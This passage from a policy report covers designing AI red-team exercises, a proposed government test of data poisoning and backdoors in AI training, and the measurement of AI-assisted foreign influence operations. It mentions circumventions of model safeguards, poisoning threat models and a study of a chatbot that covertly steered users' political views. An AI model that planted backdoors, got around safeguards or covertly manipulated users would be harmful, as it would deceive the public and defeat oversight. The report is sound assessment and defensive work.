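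For a live attack on a system that contains AI, Sinha and colleagues recommend adding AI specialists to an established cyber red team, because real attackers go for the weakest part of a system, whether or not it is the AI. The team should also be independent of whoever built the system. MITRE's *AI Red Teaming* (2024), a memo from a nonprofit that operates federally funded research centres, advises government to require independent testing of high-risk AI before buying it and while it is in use.

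### The comparison group

To measure uplift, organisers need some teams to do the same task without a model. A 2024 RAND study of biological attack planning included this comparison. It used models from the summer of 2023, so its results are out of date, but its design is still useful.

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest randomly assigned 12 three-person teams to four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two language models. Without random assignment, the most eager or skilled people might choose the model, and their skill would look like uplift from it. Each team had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours' work per member, to write an attack plan. Experts then rated each plan's feasibility on a nine-point scale.

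Teams without a model averaged 3.52 points and teams with one averaged 3.30. If the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough to support an effective attack.

The researchers also added three teams with different backgrounds and gave each a model. Two that knew little about biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, which was highly experienced with models, scored 5.24, the best result in the study, though mostly by reading published research carefully. RAND concluded that a team's make-up mattered more than access to a model. No similar teams worked without a model, so the study can't show whether the models helped these three teams.

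Safeguards also affected the result, because one of the two models refused many detailed questions and its users fell back on internet searches. A hostile state with a retrained open-weight model would not face those refusals. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that tests of safeguards should always include an unguarded version of the same model. Adding that version to RAND's design would give three groups. Comparing teams using the unguarded model with teams using no model would measure what the model can contribute, and comparing them with teams using the guarded model would measure what the safeguards prevent.

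### How many teams

A small exercise can miss a large effect. The smallest difference between two groups that an exercise is likely to detect is roughly

2.8 × standard deviation × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of teams in each group, and the standard deviation measures how widely scores vary among teams with the same tools. The 2.8 is the sum of two conventional values, 1.96, which limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. With eight teams in each group, the square root is 0.5, so the smallest detectable difference is 1.4 standard deviations. An exact calculation for such small groups gives about 1.5.

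Suppose, using invented figures, that teams without a model need 40 hours on average to break into a test network, with a standard deviation of 10 hours.

| Teams a side | Smallest difference likely to be detected | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.4 standard deviations | 14 |
| 16 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 32 | 0.7 | 7 |
| 63 | 0.5 | 5 |

With eight teams on each side, the organisers would fail to detect a seven-hour saving from the model about seven times in ten. They might then report "no significant difference" for a tool that cuts the attacker's work by more than a sixth. To detect a difference half as large, they would need four times as many teams.

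The same arithmetic applies to RAND's study. Given the spread of its scores, comparing four teams with eight could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 points or more. The results are compatible with a model making plans anywhere from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. They are good evidence against a dramatic improvement in 2023, but they don't rule out a modest one.

Few governments can afford 126 expert teams. It is cheaper to have each team do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order. Each team is compared with itself, so differences in skill between teams largely cancel out. If teams' scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, sixteen teams can detect a difference of 0.7 standard deviations. The same sixteen split into two groups could only detect a difference twice as large. However, each team has to do twice as much work, and people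 may carry over what they learned from the first task to the second. Organisers who can't run even this smaller exercise should present theirs as a set of case studies and make no claim about the size of the uplift.

### Scoring

Organisers should set the scoring rules before they see any results. For an attack on a network, they might record how far the team got, how long it took and whether the defenders noticed. Scoring each step separately shows which step held the team back and whether the model helped with it.

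When experts judge quality, the method used to combine their scores can change the ranking. Mouton and colleagues had four biologists and four security experts score each plan, and took the geometric mean of the biological and operational scores (the square root of their product). One team scored 4.50 for operations and 1.25 for biology, which gives a geometric mean of 2.37 and an ordinary average of 2.88. The lower figure is more sensible because a plan that fails on either biology or operations can't succeed through strength in the other.

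The judges first scored the plans alone and then met for two days. For each plan, the judge with the lowest score explained it first, then the judge with the highest, and everyone scored again. This discussion lowered scores by more than half a point on average. The team with the best score had started late, and the judges never discussed its plan this way, so part of its lead may come from more lenient judging. Judges should use the same procedure for every team and should not know which teams had a model.

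Tests of a model need a precise definition of failure. In NIST's pilot, an application failed if it either released forbidden information or withheld permitted information. Without the second condition, an application that refused every request would get a perfect score. The definition was still hard to apply: when NIST's annotators made 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, they answered yes in 185, no in 445, and couldn't tell in 111. The failure rate was 29% with the undecided cases excluded. In a smaller, calibrated set of 267 judgements, it was 18%. The measured rate may therefore depend heavily on how annotators interpret the rules.

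The kind of test also affects the score. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe how five organisations submitted seven applications for three types of testing. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), preset prompts check what an application can do, red teaming puts it under stress, and field tests examine ordinary use. On a ten-point risk scale, one meal planner scored 6.3 with preset prompts, 3.4 in red teaming and 2.8 in field tests. Its overall score equalled the highest of these, 6.3. A minister who saw only that figure might wrongly conclude that attackers had broken the application easily.

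### The report

Organisers should agree before the exercise who will publish the results, in what form and by what date. The CAMLIS exercise, held in Arlington, Virginia, in October 2024, shows what can happen if they don't. Kennedy and colleagues say only that an undisclosed part of the US government was a partner. Two teams tested products from four companies, trying to cause failures in six risk categories from a NIST framework. They also judged whether the framework was useful for this work.

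The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* lists the targets as Meta's open-weight model Llama, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security product from Robust Intelligence. Participants found 139 new ways around the safeguards, and they found some of NIST's categories too vague to use. The count of 139 doesn't show how many attempts failed or how serious the successes were.

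The full report was never published. Several people familiar with the matter told *Wired* that officials withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had already been very difficult under President Biden. One anonymous participant suspected that the report was withheld because of hostility to work on diversity. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment. The humanities scholar on the team confirms in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the report remained unpublished, and hints that the change of government in January 2025 was the reason. There is good evidence that the report was not published, but the evidence for the motive rests on anonymous accounts. The Trump administration's AI action plan later called for this kind of testing.

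Secrecy also limited what people could learn from Eligible Receiver. Michael Sare, the retired Navy captain who had led the red team, was still filing freedom-of-information requests for the documents more than twenty years later. He and Abernethy had wanted the public to have a case study of the country's weaknesses.

A full report could serve as a guide for attackers, so there are good reasons to withhold some details. This applies especially to AI models, because developers often have no known fix for a weakness and can't recall copies of an open-weight model. Sinha and colleagues therefore expect some disclosures to take longer and involve more parties. MITRE still recommends publishing test reports where appropriate. A workable compromise is to write a restricted report with the details that owners need and a public one with the question, method, scores and main lessons. Giving an outside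 partner a contractual right to publish the public report would make it harder to suppress.

### Follow-up

An exercise improves security only if somebody acts on it. Eligible Receiver had unusually clear consequences. In December 1998 the Defense Department set up its first joint cyber command, a task force that later developed into US Cyber Command. Solar Sunrise, a series of real intrusions a few months after the exercise, had exposed the same weaknesses and also contributed to the decision. But not everything improved. The National Security Archive's *New documents demonstrate the multi-agency impact of Eligible Receiver 97-1 (ER97-1)* points out that the department's technical staff was shrinking while the area it had to defend was growing.

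Governments can set aside money before an exercise to shorten the delay between finding a problem and fixing it. Breaking Defense (2026) describes a US Army exercise in which 14 company executives discussed how to handle a hypothetical conflict. The Army had already set aside funds for rapid purchases, and planned to buy some of the AI tools suggested in the exercise and test them with two cyber defence units. This approach creates a conflict of interest if the executives propose tools that their own companies sell.

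Findings that affect several departments need an owner senior enough to settle disputes between them. After the 1995 exercises, participants widely agreed that one office close to the president should lead the response. MITRE instead proposes separate oversight offices for the intelligence agencies, the military and civilian departments. A central office is better at resolving disputes between departments, while separate offices know their own systems. Either way, each weakness needs a named person responsible for fixing it, a budget, a deadline and a retest date.

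### How exercises go wrong

Someone who did not attend an exercise can often spot a flaw in its design from the report.

| Fault | How it shows | What the reader should ask |
|---|---|---|
| No baseline | The report counts successes with a model and gives no figure without one | How did similar attackers do without the model? |
| Vague risk categories | Judges disagree, or file similar failures under different headings | What exactly counted as a failure? |
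| Outdated models | The report gives no model version or test date, or stronger models have since appeared | Has anyone repeated the test? |
| Secret results | Participants or the press describe findings that no official document contains | Who can release a summary, and when? |
| No owner for the fixes | Recommendations are addressed to "agencies" in general | Which office will do this, with what money? |

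Readers can also make too much of an exercise in which every attack fails, because it doesn't prove that there are no weaknesses. If 20 independent attacks on a utility all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Showing that the rate is below 3% would take about 100 failures in a row. In the invented example of expected loss, the state succeeded in 2% of its attempts without models and 3% with them. No exercise of a realistic size could tell those two rates apart by counting break-ins alone, which is another reason to measure time and progress at each step.

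### Proposed attacks on AI developers' training systems

The exercises so far have mostly tested finished models, networks or officials. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, propose that the US government also test whether an adversary could secretly alter a model while a company is training it. They cite Eligible Receiver as the precedent. They worry that one model compromised by data poisoning or a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) could affect every agency that uses it.

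In such an attack, an intruder usually gets into the developer's systems first and then tampers with the training. Few people are expert in both, so Banerjee and Aarne would split the exercise. Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to reach the training data and computers. Specialist security firms would be given various levels of access and try to corrupt a model. At first these firms would have full access, plenty of time and knowledge of the defences. Organisers would then remove these advantages round by round until they found the weakest set of defences that still stopped the attack.

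One or two large AI companies would volunteer for a pilot, and two or three more would join in the second year. By the third year the government could make participation compulsory for leading developers that hold large federal contracts or that it has designated as critical infrastructure. The government would classify the detailed results, but participating companies would share anonymised lessons.

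Banerjee and Aarne are not confident that their plan is realistic enough. They would use separate test computers and a replica of the training process, because an attack on a real training run could permanently corrupt the model and waste millions of dollars in computing. They also don't know how to test poisoning in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Later training may remove the planted behaviour, so a realistic test would have to follow the model through every stage. If the attack worked on a real model and couldn't be undone, the developer might have to start again at ruinous cost.

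Splitting the exercise also means that each half could appear to succeed even though the whole attack would fail, because the intelligence team might gain less access than the specialists' attack requires. Organisers could reduce this risk by giving the specialists, in at least one round, exactly the access the first team obtained. The comparison with Eligible Receiver is also imperfect, because the Defense Department could order attacks on its own networks, whereas the pilot depends on volunteers. The companies most confident in their security may be the most likely to volunteer.

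The government could begin with a narrower test that avoids most of these difficulties. A red team could try to place a harmless marker in a company's store of training data and see whether anyone notices before training begins. With little risk to a real model, this would show whether an intruder could plant poisoned data undetected, though not whether the poisoned data can survive training.

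## Assessing influence operations aimed at domestic audiences

For an influence operation to work, members of the domestic audience, meaning the public of the target country, have to see the propaganda, believe it and perhaps act on it. Language models have made propaganda much cheaper to produce, but there is far less evidence that they have made it easier to reach people, persuade them or get them to act.

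### What a model changes at each stage

| Stage | What a model changes | What still limits the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Research | It sorts large amounts of data into profiles of people and groups | The profiles may be wrong, with no easy way to check |
| Personas | It writes in the voices of hundreds of invented people | New accounts have no followers, and platforms remove them |
| Content | It drafts, translates and rewords text in minutes | Readers have limited attention, and hosted models refuse some requests |
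| Distribution | It helps write software that runs many accounts | The operator still needs followers, advertising or a broadcaster |
| Measurement | It turns raw figures into reports | Likes and views don't show belief, and fake accounts can produce them |

In the research stage, models do work that used to need a team of analysts. Anthropic found a platform, linked to an Istanbul technology company, that combined census data with millions of voter records for all 222 Malaysian parliamentary constituencies. Its operators wanted to exploit divisions over race, religion and royalty. Iranian state bodies used Claude to build databases of foreign officials and opposition figures.

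Operators next invent people to deliver the message. A team at a private Chinese company, probably working for provincial governments, posed as immigrants, students, mothers and investors living in the United States. According to OpenAI, the team stressed believable, lasting accounts of daily life in its work reports. A model can write such a life story immediately, but a social media account takes time to gain followers.

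Small language models can write the text for influence operations. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, ran four of them on ordinary consumer hardware, gave them eight political personas and had them reply to 180 threads from a Reddit debating forum. None of the 11,520 replies was a refusal. The replies matched their personas well, with median scores of 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5. Replies were more extreme when the models answered a counter-argument instead of the opening post. For far-left and far-right personas, the share of replies that were strongly worded and openly partisan rose from 42–64% to 69–85%, depending on the model.

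These scores came from another run of Qwen3-30B, a small model that was also one of the four tested. No human rated the replies, and Olejnik did not measure persuasion. The test is good evidence that an operator can produce large amounts of partisan text without a provider watching. The findings could also help catch such operators, because a persona that stays unusually consistent across many topics may be a machine.

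In the content stage, the clearest benefit to operators is that they can produce more text. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, sometimes rewriting one story in opposite political directions for different readers. Operators also try to hide their use of models. One user, probably in Russia, asked ChatGPT to avoid the long dashes that many readers associate with AI. Somebody then removed the dashes from an article on a Ghanaian news site, leaving a garbled sentence.

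Some of the content is forged. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to produce fake documents from the country's gendarmerie and defence ministry. DHS has published a study of AI forgeries, *Impacts of Adversarial Use of Generative AI on Homeland Security*. According to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Evaluates Tech Used to Create Digital Content Forgeries*, the study considers how foreign governments and other groups could use AI-made fakes as weapons. It reportedly favours using both trained people and automated tools that examine a fake's context, but finds that other ways to stop fakes from spreading are also needed.

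Language models help least with distribution. A case involving the Russian network Rybar came close to a natural experiment. One of its users had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed tweet drew over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed drew 57 from an account with 827. The size of the existing audience therefore probably mattered much more than the text.

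Operators also have trouble with measurement. The Malaysian platform had a dashboard for tracking likes and views, but it also let users order artificial views. One request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. A client who saw only the totals could not tell how many real people had watched.

### The Breakout Scale

*The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposes six categories of influence operation based on breakout, which is the spread of an operation beyond its own accounts to real people, other platforms or the press. Outsiders can seldom measure a change in public opinion while an operation is under way, but they can see where its messages have spread.

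| Category | What has happened | Nimmo's example |
|---|---|---|
| One | The message stays in one community on one platform | A Polish campaign produced 15,000 tweets in minutes in 2017 and died out within hours |
| Two | It spreads between communities on one platform, or appears on several platforms without spreading | The Chinese network Spamouflage posted on three platforms, and only its own accounts reacted |
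| Three | It spreads among real users on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory, before the press reported it |
| Four | Mainstream media carry it | Reuters briefly reported a false story about Qatar's World Cup from an Iranian fake website |
| Five | A celebrity or politician repeats it | Donald Trump repeated a claim about Google in 2016 that the Russian outlet Sputnik had promoted |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | Democratic Party officials resigned after Russia leaked stolen emails in 2016 |

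OpenAI did not rate the 2025 campaign against Sanae Takaichi, but it published enough evidence for an assessor to do so. The assessor first lists where the operators planted their material. They used several platforms, including X, Pixiv, Blogspot and YouTube, which rules out Category One. The assessor then looks for real people passing the material on. The YouTube videos had at most four views each, the most popular image on Pixiv had 108, and most posts drew no reaction, which puts the campaign in Category Two.

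The third step is to consider what may be missing from the evidence. The platforms had already removed many of the accounts, and some of the removed posts may have done better than those that survived. The operators also claimed to have asked Japanese influencers for help. If a well-known influencer had repeated the message, the campaign would have reached Category Five even if few people saw the original posts.

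OpenAI linked the user behind this campaign to Spamouflage, which Nimmo had placed in Category Two five years earlier. If the campaign and Spamouflage are related, AI did not visibly improve the operators' reach.

A high category doesn't always mean a large audience. In the operation OpenAI calls "No Bell", African news sites published articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found no credible evidence that he exists, and his photograph matched a law student's profile on a Russian website. The placements put the operation at the low end of Category Four, although its largest Facebook page had only about 3,000 followers. An assessor would still need to know how many people read the articles.

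*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale works for operations meant to go viral, but not for those that build relationships or quietly join a community. Alternatives include the Impact-Risk Index and the Response-Impact Framework. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* compares them and warns that they use different words for impact. Two assessors who both report "high impact" may therefore mean different things.

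### Chinese, Russian and Iranian operations in 2025 and 2026

| Operation | Who ran it | What the model did | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyber special operations" | Chinese law enforcement | Edited reports; by the user's account, local models also did monitoring, translation and writing | Not rated |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Probably China; institution unknown | Wrote comments and drew cartoons against US policy | One |
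| Rybar | A Russian network | Wrote and translated posts | High Three |
| "No Bell" | Probably Russia | Wrote articles about African politics | Low Four |
| Radio Lengo Songo, Central African Republic | An operator linked to Russian intelligence | Wrote scripts and staff contracts | Four |
| State-media newsrooms | Staff and contractors of Russian outlets | Edited and translated news | Not rated |
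| Three propaganda bodies | Iranian state institutions | Wrote plans, manuals and posts | Three |

The ratings come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company can see only its own users, so the absence of China from Anthropic's nine influence cases is weak evidence about Chinese activity. However, Chinese state-linked users did use Claude for surveillance, so they were willing to use a foreign model for at least some work.

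The "cyber special operations" are the largest programme in the table, if the user who described them was truthful. The user said that 300 people worked on them in one province, that other provinces had similar teams, and that the work covered more than 300 foreign platforms. Operators used more than 100 tactics, many of which had little to do with persuading the public. They spread a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian, and filed false complaints to get critics' accounts restricted. The user said they once posed as American immigration officials to warn a dissident that his public statements were illegal.

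OpenAI matched several of these claims to material online, including posts about Jie's supposed death. The evidence that the programme relies on locally run open-weight models is weaker. The user wrote that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5 and YOLOv8, an image-recognition model, but OpenAI could not confirm this. Even if the teams did experiment with these models, that would not show that the programme relies on them, so an assessor should attribute the claim to the user.

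Russian operators did best when they already had an outlet. In the Central African Republic, one used Claude to produce daily material for a radio station founded by the Wagner mercenary group. The same person also used Claude to draft contracts requiring loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and to score staff to help decide whom to dismiss. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used Claude to write articles for Russian outlets and spread invented claims about President Maia Sandu before the September 2025 election. Anthropic matched one of the editor's texts exactly to a published post with about 2,000 views.

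The Iranian institutions used Claude more for planning. Claude wrote operating manuals, designed personas and turned government bulletins into posts in six languages. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, one operator attributed false claims to Western research institutes, including RAND and CSIS. Channels aligned with Iran's Revolutionary Guards carried some of the material on Eitaa, an Iranian messaging service. Much of the audience that Anthropic could see was therefore inside Iran, and the operation's effect on the public in any rival country is unknown.

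### What persuasion experiments show

Experiments leave little doubt that language models can change people's minds in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Extra training for persuasion increased a model's effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Personalising the message or using a larger model had smaller effects. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, which would matter less to a propagandist than to an honest campaigner. Olejnik notes that a small retrained Llama model matched or beat GPT-4o in several of these tests, so a state could get much of this persuasive effect from an open-weight model.

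Commercial models also differ in how persuasive they are. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes a November 2025 experiment with 6,157 people in which Grok 4 was less persuasive than Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 or GPT-5. Telling people that a model is foreign may not make it less persuasive. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found that a model's perceived national origin made no difference to its effect, although people changed their views more slowly on political topics than on others.

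*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest comparison of language models with human persuaders. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first two, British participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

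| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The models won largely because they supplied more information faster. They averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held a model to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A fake account that poses as an ordinary voter has to write like one, so on this evidence it would lose much of the model's advantage. It would still match a coached debater, though, and one operator could run many such accounts at once.

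Only one of the four experiments measured behavior. In that experiment, models were more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for the charity Save the Children.

None of these results shows that a covert campaign would work. The participants had agreed to take part, and in the first experiment the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. They gave their opinions immediately afterwards. A voter scrolling on a phone may never see the message, can stop reading after one line, and will hear from the other side before polling day.

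Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to measure the difference. They built a general-purpose chatbot, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, and randomly divided them into three groups for the next eight weeks. One group's chatbot subtly argued against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

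| | Eight weeks of stealth | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 standard deviations | 0.36 standard deviations |
| On a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| On a yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

Lack of opportunity was part of the reason, since after five weeks only a third of the stealth group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but the share still reached only 60%. Passing remarks also evidently persuade less than a sustained argument, because even if the whole effect came from that 60%, it would amount to about 0.06 standard deviations each, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

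The result is less reassuring than the paper's title suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the yes-or-no vote runs from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended one, and a shift of 3.7 points would decide many elections. The experiment tested what the owner of a chatbot could do, which is more relevant to a state with power over a popular AI company than to one that runs fake accounts, because fake accounts can go wherever people are already arguing about politics. Olejnik cites an unattributed report that AI comments, especially personalised ones, outperformed human comments on the same Reddit forum that supplied his threads. But people go to that forum to have their views challenged, which makes it a favourable place for persuasion.

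An operation's effect on public opinion depends on how many people it reaches. Suppose, using invented figures, that a conversation with a model raises a voter's support for a policy by 10 percentage points on average, and that an operation gets 2% of voters to have such a conversation. Support across the electorate then rises by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points. That could decide a very close referendum, but quoting the 10 points as the operation's effect would overstate it by a factor of 50.

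### Seeding websites so that chatbots repeat a claim

A state can also try to reach people through chatbots it does not control. It fills websites with its claims, hoping that developers will collect the pages as training data or that a chatbot will find them when it searches the web. A site with almost no human readers could still influence people this way. Recorded Future's *Emerging AI Threats* describes a Russia-linked network called Pravda that runs propaganda sites posing as news outlets and manipulates trusted sources such as Wikipedia.

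Estimates of how often chatbots repeat the Pravda network's false claims differ widely. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated them in about a third of its tests. In a smaller study published later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, Alyukov and colleagues found disinformation in 5% of chatbots' answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%.

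The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap. NewsGuard built its questions around false claims the network was known to have spread, so its figure is a poor measure of ordinary use. Alyukov and colleagues thought chatbots mostly cited the sites when reliable sources had little on the subject. If so, seeding would work best on obscure claims, which few people ask about. Both studies also tested models that developers have since replaced.

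An assessor who commissions a new test should use real questions from the public, with web search both on and off. The scoring should separate answers that repeat a claim from those that mention it to correct it. A false answer does not prove that seeding caused it, because the chatbot could have picked up the same claim from an official Russian outlet. The sources the chatbot cites can help show where the claim came from.

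### Scarce attention and coordinated agents

One view is that making content cheaper to produce matters little, because people can only read so much and already have more than enough to read. The recent operations mostly support this view. Anthropic found that most of the content in its cases drew little or no authentic engagement, and that the widest real reach came through state broadcasters. The 8,913 articles the French agency identified got no further than Category Two. Cheaper text has allowed larger campaigns, as Goldstein and colleagues expected, but the campaigns' audiences have not grown to match.

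The other view is that agents will do more than increase the volume of content. Olejnik describes work by Schroeder and colleagues on "malicious AI swarms", groups of agents that coordinate and adjust their behaviour to win engagement. Such agents could hold conversations and become familiar members of a community. Schroeder and colleagues offer a theory of the risk but no measurements, so the case for it rests on reasoning and a few early examples.

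People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition movement rather than a state, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and copy his style. They then used it to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently thought they were talking to him. The contacts already trusted the activist, so the operators did not have to compete for their attention. The operators shared an agent that kept its instructions in long-term memory, so it could keep producing material without a person directing each session. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two and could not say how much real engagement its accounts drew.

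The disagreement is about whether agents can cheaply draw large numbers of real people into long conversations. If they can, the large effects found in experiments with paid participants are a reasonable guide to the danger. So far there is good evidence that mass posting does not draw people in this way, and very little evidence either way about agents that befriend people first.

### What an assessor should ask for

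| Measure | Useful evidence | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Reach among real users | The number of different people in the target country who saw the material, with fake accounts removed | Adding up views, which may be automatic or repeated |
| Change in belief | Surveys before and after, comparing people who saw the material with similar people who didn't | Treating online comments as public opinion |
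| Change in conduct | Votes, donations, attendance at protests, or critics falling silent | Assuming that the operation caused whatever followed it |

Assessment naturally starts with reach, because a message that nobody sees can't change anyone's mind. Platforms hold the best data on reach, and published figures need careful interpretation. News outlets reported that up to 126 million American Facebook users could have seen posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency between 2015 and 2017. As Nimmo points out, that figure shows that the operation was big, but not what it achieved. It also leaves out other platforms and how often each person saw the posts.

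Changes in belief are harder to measure because a survey has to begin before the operation does, and investigators usually find operations late. A government that expects interference in an election can prepare by running regular surveys on the likely topics. Online comments are a poor substitute for surveys because most people who read a post never react to it.

Behaviour can be easier to observe, but it is often hard to interpret. In May 2016 the Internet Research Agency organised two opposing rallies in Houston and encouraged people to bring guns to one of them. Fewer than a dozen people came to that rally and about 60 to the other, and nobody was hurt. Nimmo at first considered this a success for the Russians but later doubted it, because nobody outside the operation knew what its organisers had wanted.

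An operation that aims to silence particular people can succeed with a small audience. OpenAI's *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* argues that likes and retweets are the wrong way to judge Chinese operations. For the "cyber special operations", an assessor should ask whether the targets lost their accounts, posted less or gave up. The ChatGPT user claimed that some had, but several of the best-known targets were still active at the end of November 2025.

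The number of posts is a poor measure for any of these purposes. The same user recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. Post counts mainly reflect the operator's effort, and they are becoming less reliable even for that, because an operator using a model can produce a thousand posts with little more effort than ten. The count may also rise when an operation is failing, as operators replace accounts that platforms have removed and repost the same material.

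## Assessing foreign campaigns against AI adoption

The foreign campaigns that come closest to attacking AI adoption have mainly targeted data centres and OpenAI's reputation. American politicians and investors have blamed foreign powers for the public's dislike of data centres. An assessor will probably have to judge how much of that blame the evidence supports.

### Two operations that used ChatGPT

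In June 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Both groups wrote their prompts in simplified Chinese and asked for short comments and cartoons in English. Accounts that appeared to be fake then posted these on X.

The Chinese provincial governments' contractors who posed as immigrants and students probably ran the first campaign, "Data Center Bandwagon". They asked for comic strips about a capacity auction, in which a grid operator pays power stations to be available in future years. The comments had to argue that data centres and AI raise peak demand, that this raises capacity prices, and that ordinary households pay. The accounts posted the results beside links to genuine news stories. Much of the underlying news was true, so the deception was mainly about who was posting.

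OpenAI found that, as well as its posts about data centres, the team had requested insults aimed at Chinese dissidents abroad and code to automate logins on several platforms. ChatGPT refused some of the requests for insults. One of the team's work reports discussed combining ordinary Facebook posts with paid advertising, a more ambitious plan than anything OpenAI observed in the data-centre posts.

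The users behind "Tech and Tariffs" wrote like people connected with China's public security system, and one called the operation's accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI could not identify their institution. They wanted cartoons that attacked American tariffs as a bid for technological dominance and showed President Trump but never Xi Jinping. The material they ordered covered many themes besides AI, and included comments repeating antisemitic tropes and content in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese script used in Taiwan.

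From late 2025, a related set of X accounts targeted OpenAI directly, posting variations on the claim that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI, the company they accuse, calls the claims entirely false. None of these accounts appeared to post text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI tied them to "Tech and Tariffs" because they reposted its material and because accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. An assessor can therefore treat the breach story as a probable part of the Chinese network's activity, but not as evidence of what a model contributed.

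OpenAI gave "Tech and Tariffs" the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale. It did not rate "Data Center Bandwagon", but found no meaningful breakout. According to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate*, OpenAI believes "Data Center Bandwagon" is the first China-linked operation it has seen use its models in the debate over data centers.

### X's 200 accounts

In late August 2026 X announced that its safety team had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200 were posting on American AI and energy policy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage*. That is 0.1% of the accounts, so data centres were a minor theme for whoever ran them.

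Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, then searched an archive of suspended accounts for "capacityauction", a hashtag visible in X's screenshots. According to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026), he found 90 posts, all from January, and identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement. He concluded that no real people had seen the posts. That goes slightly too far, because people can read a post without reacting to it, and a search for one hashtag may have missed some of the 200 accounts. But the audience was clearly tiny, whereas X's announcement of the discovery had 3.2 million views.

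The same hashtag and auction appear in OpenAI's June report, along with similar cartoons. X may have found another part of "Data Center Bandwagon". If so, the two companies' disclosures describe one operation and should count only once.

### Open media, fabricated stories and spam

The most cited figure on foreign messaging comes from *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), a report by Alethea, which sells monitoring of online threats. The report counts roughly 700 mentions of data centres in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media between January and June 2026, about four a day. It also covers several other kinds of activity, which the table lists separately, along with the cases above and the disputed donations discussed below.

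| Activity | Who is behind it | Did they hide their role? | Made with AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre posts on X | Probably a contractor for Chinese provinces | Yes | Yes, with ChatGPT |
| Claims of a ChatGPT breach | Probably a Chinese network | Yes | No sign of OpenAI's models |
| 700 state-media mentions | China, Russia and Iran | Mostly not | Some, including a Chinese television segment |
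| Fake technology articles | Storm-1516, a Russian operation | Yes | Unknown |
| Facebook pages such as "Life in Oklahoma" | Anonymous people in Bangladesh | Yes | Yes, the images |
| Donations to activist groups | An American in Shanghai; European foundations | Partly | No |

The figure of 700 is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same outlets wrote about other American troubles, or how many Americans read them. China's state media also wanted to make Beijing look good. About 46 of the articles contrasted China's success in building computing infrastructure with American failure, which serves that purpose whether or not it turns anyone against a local project.

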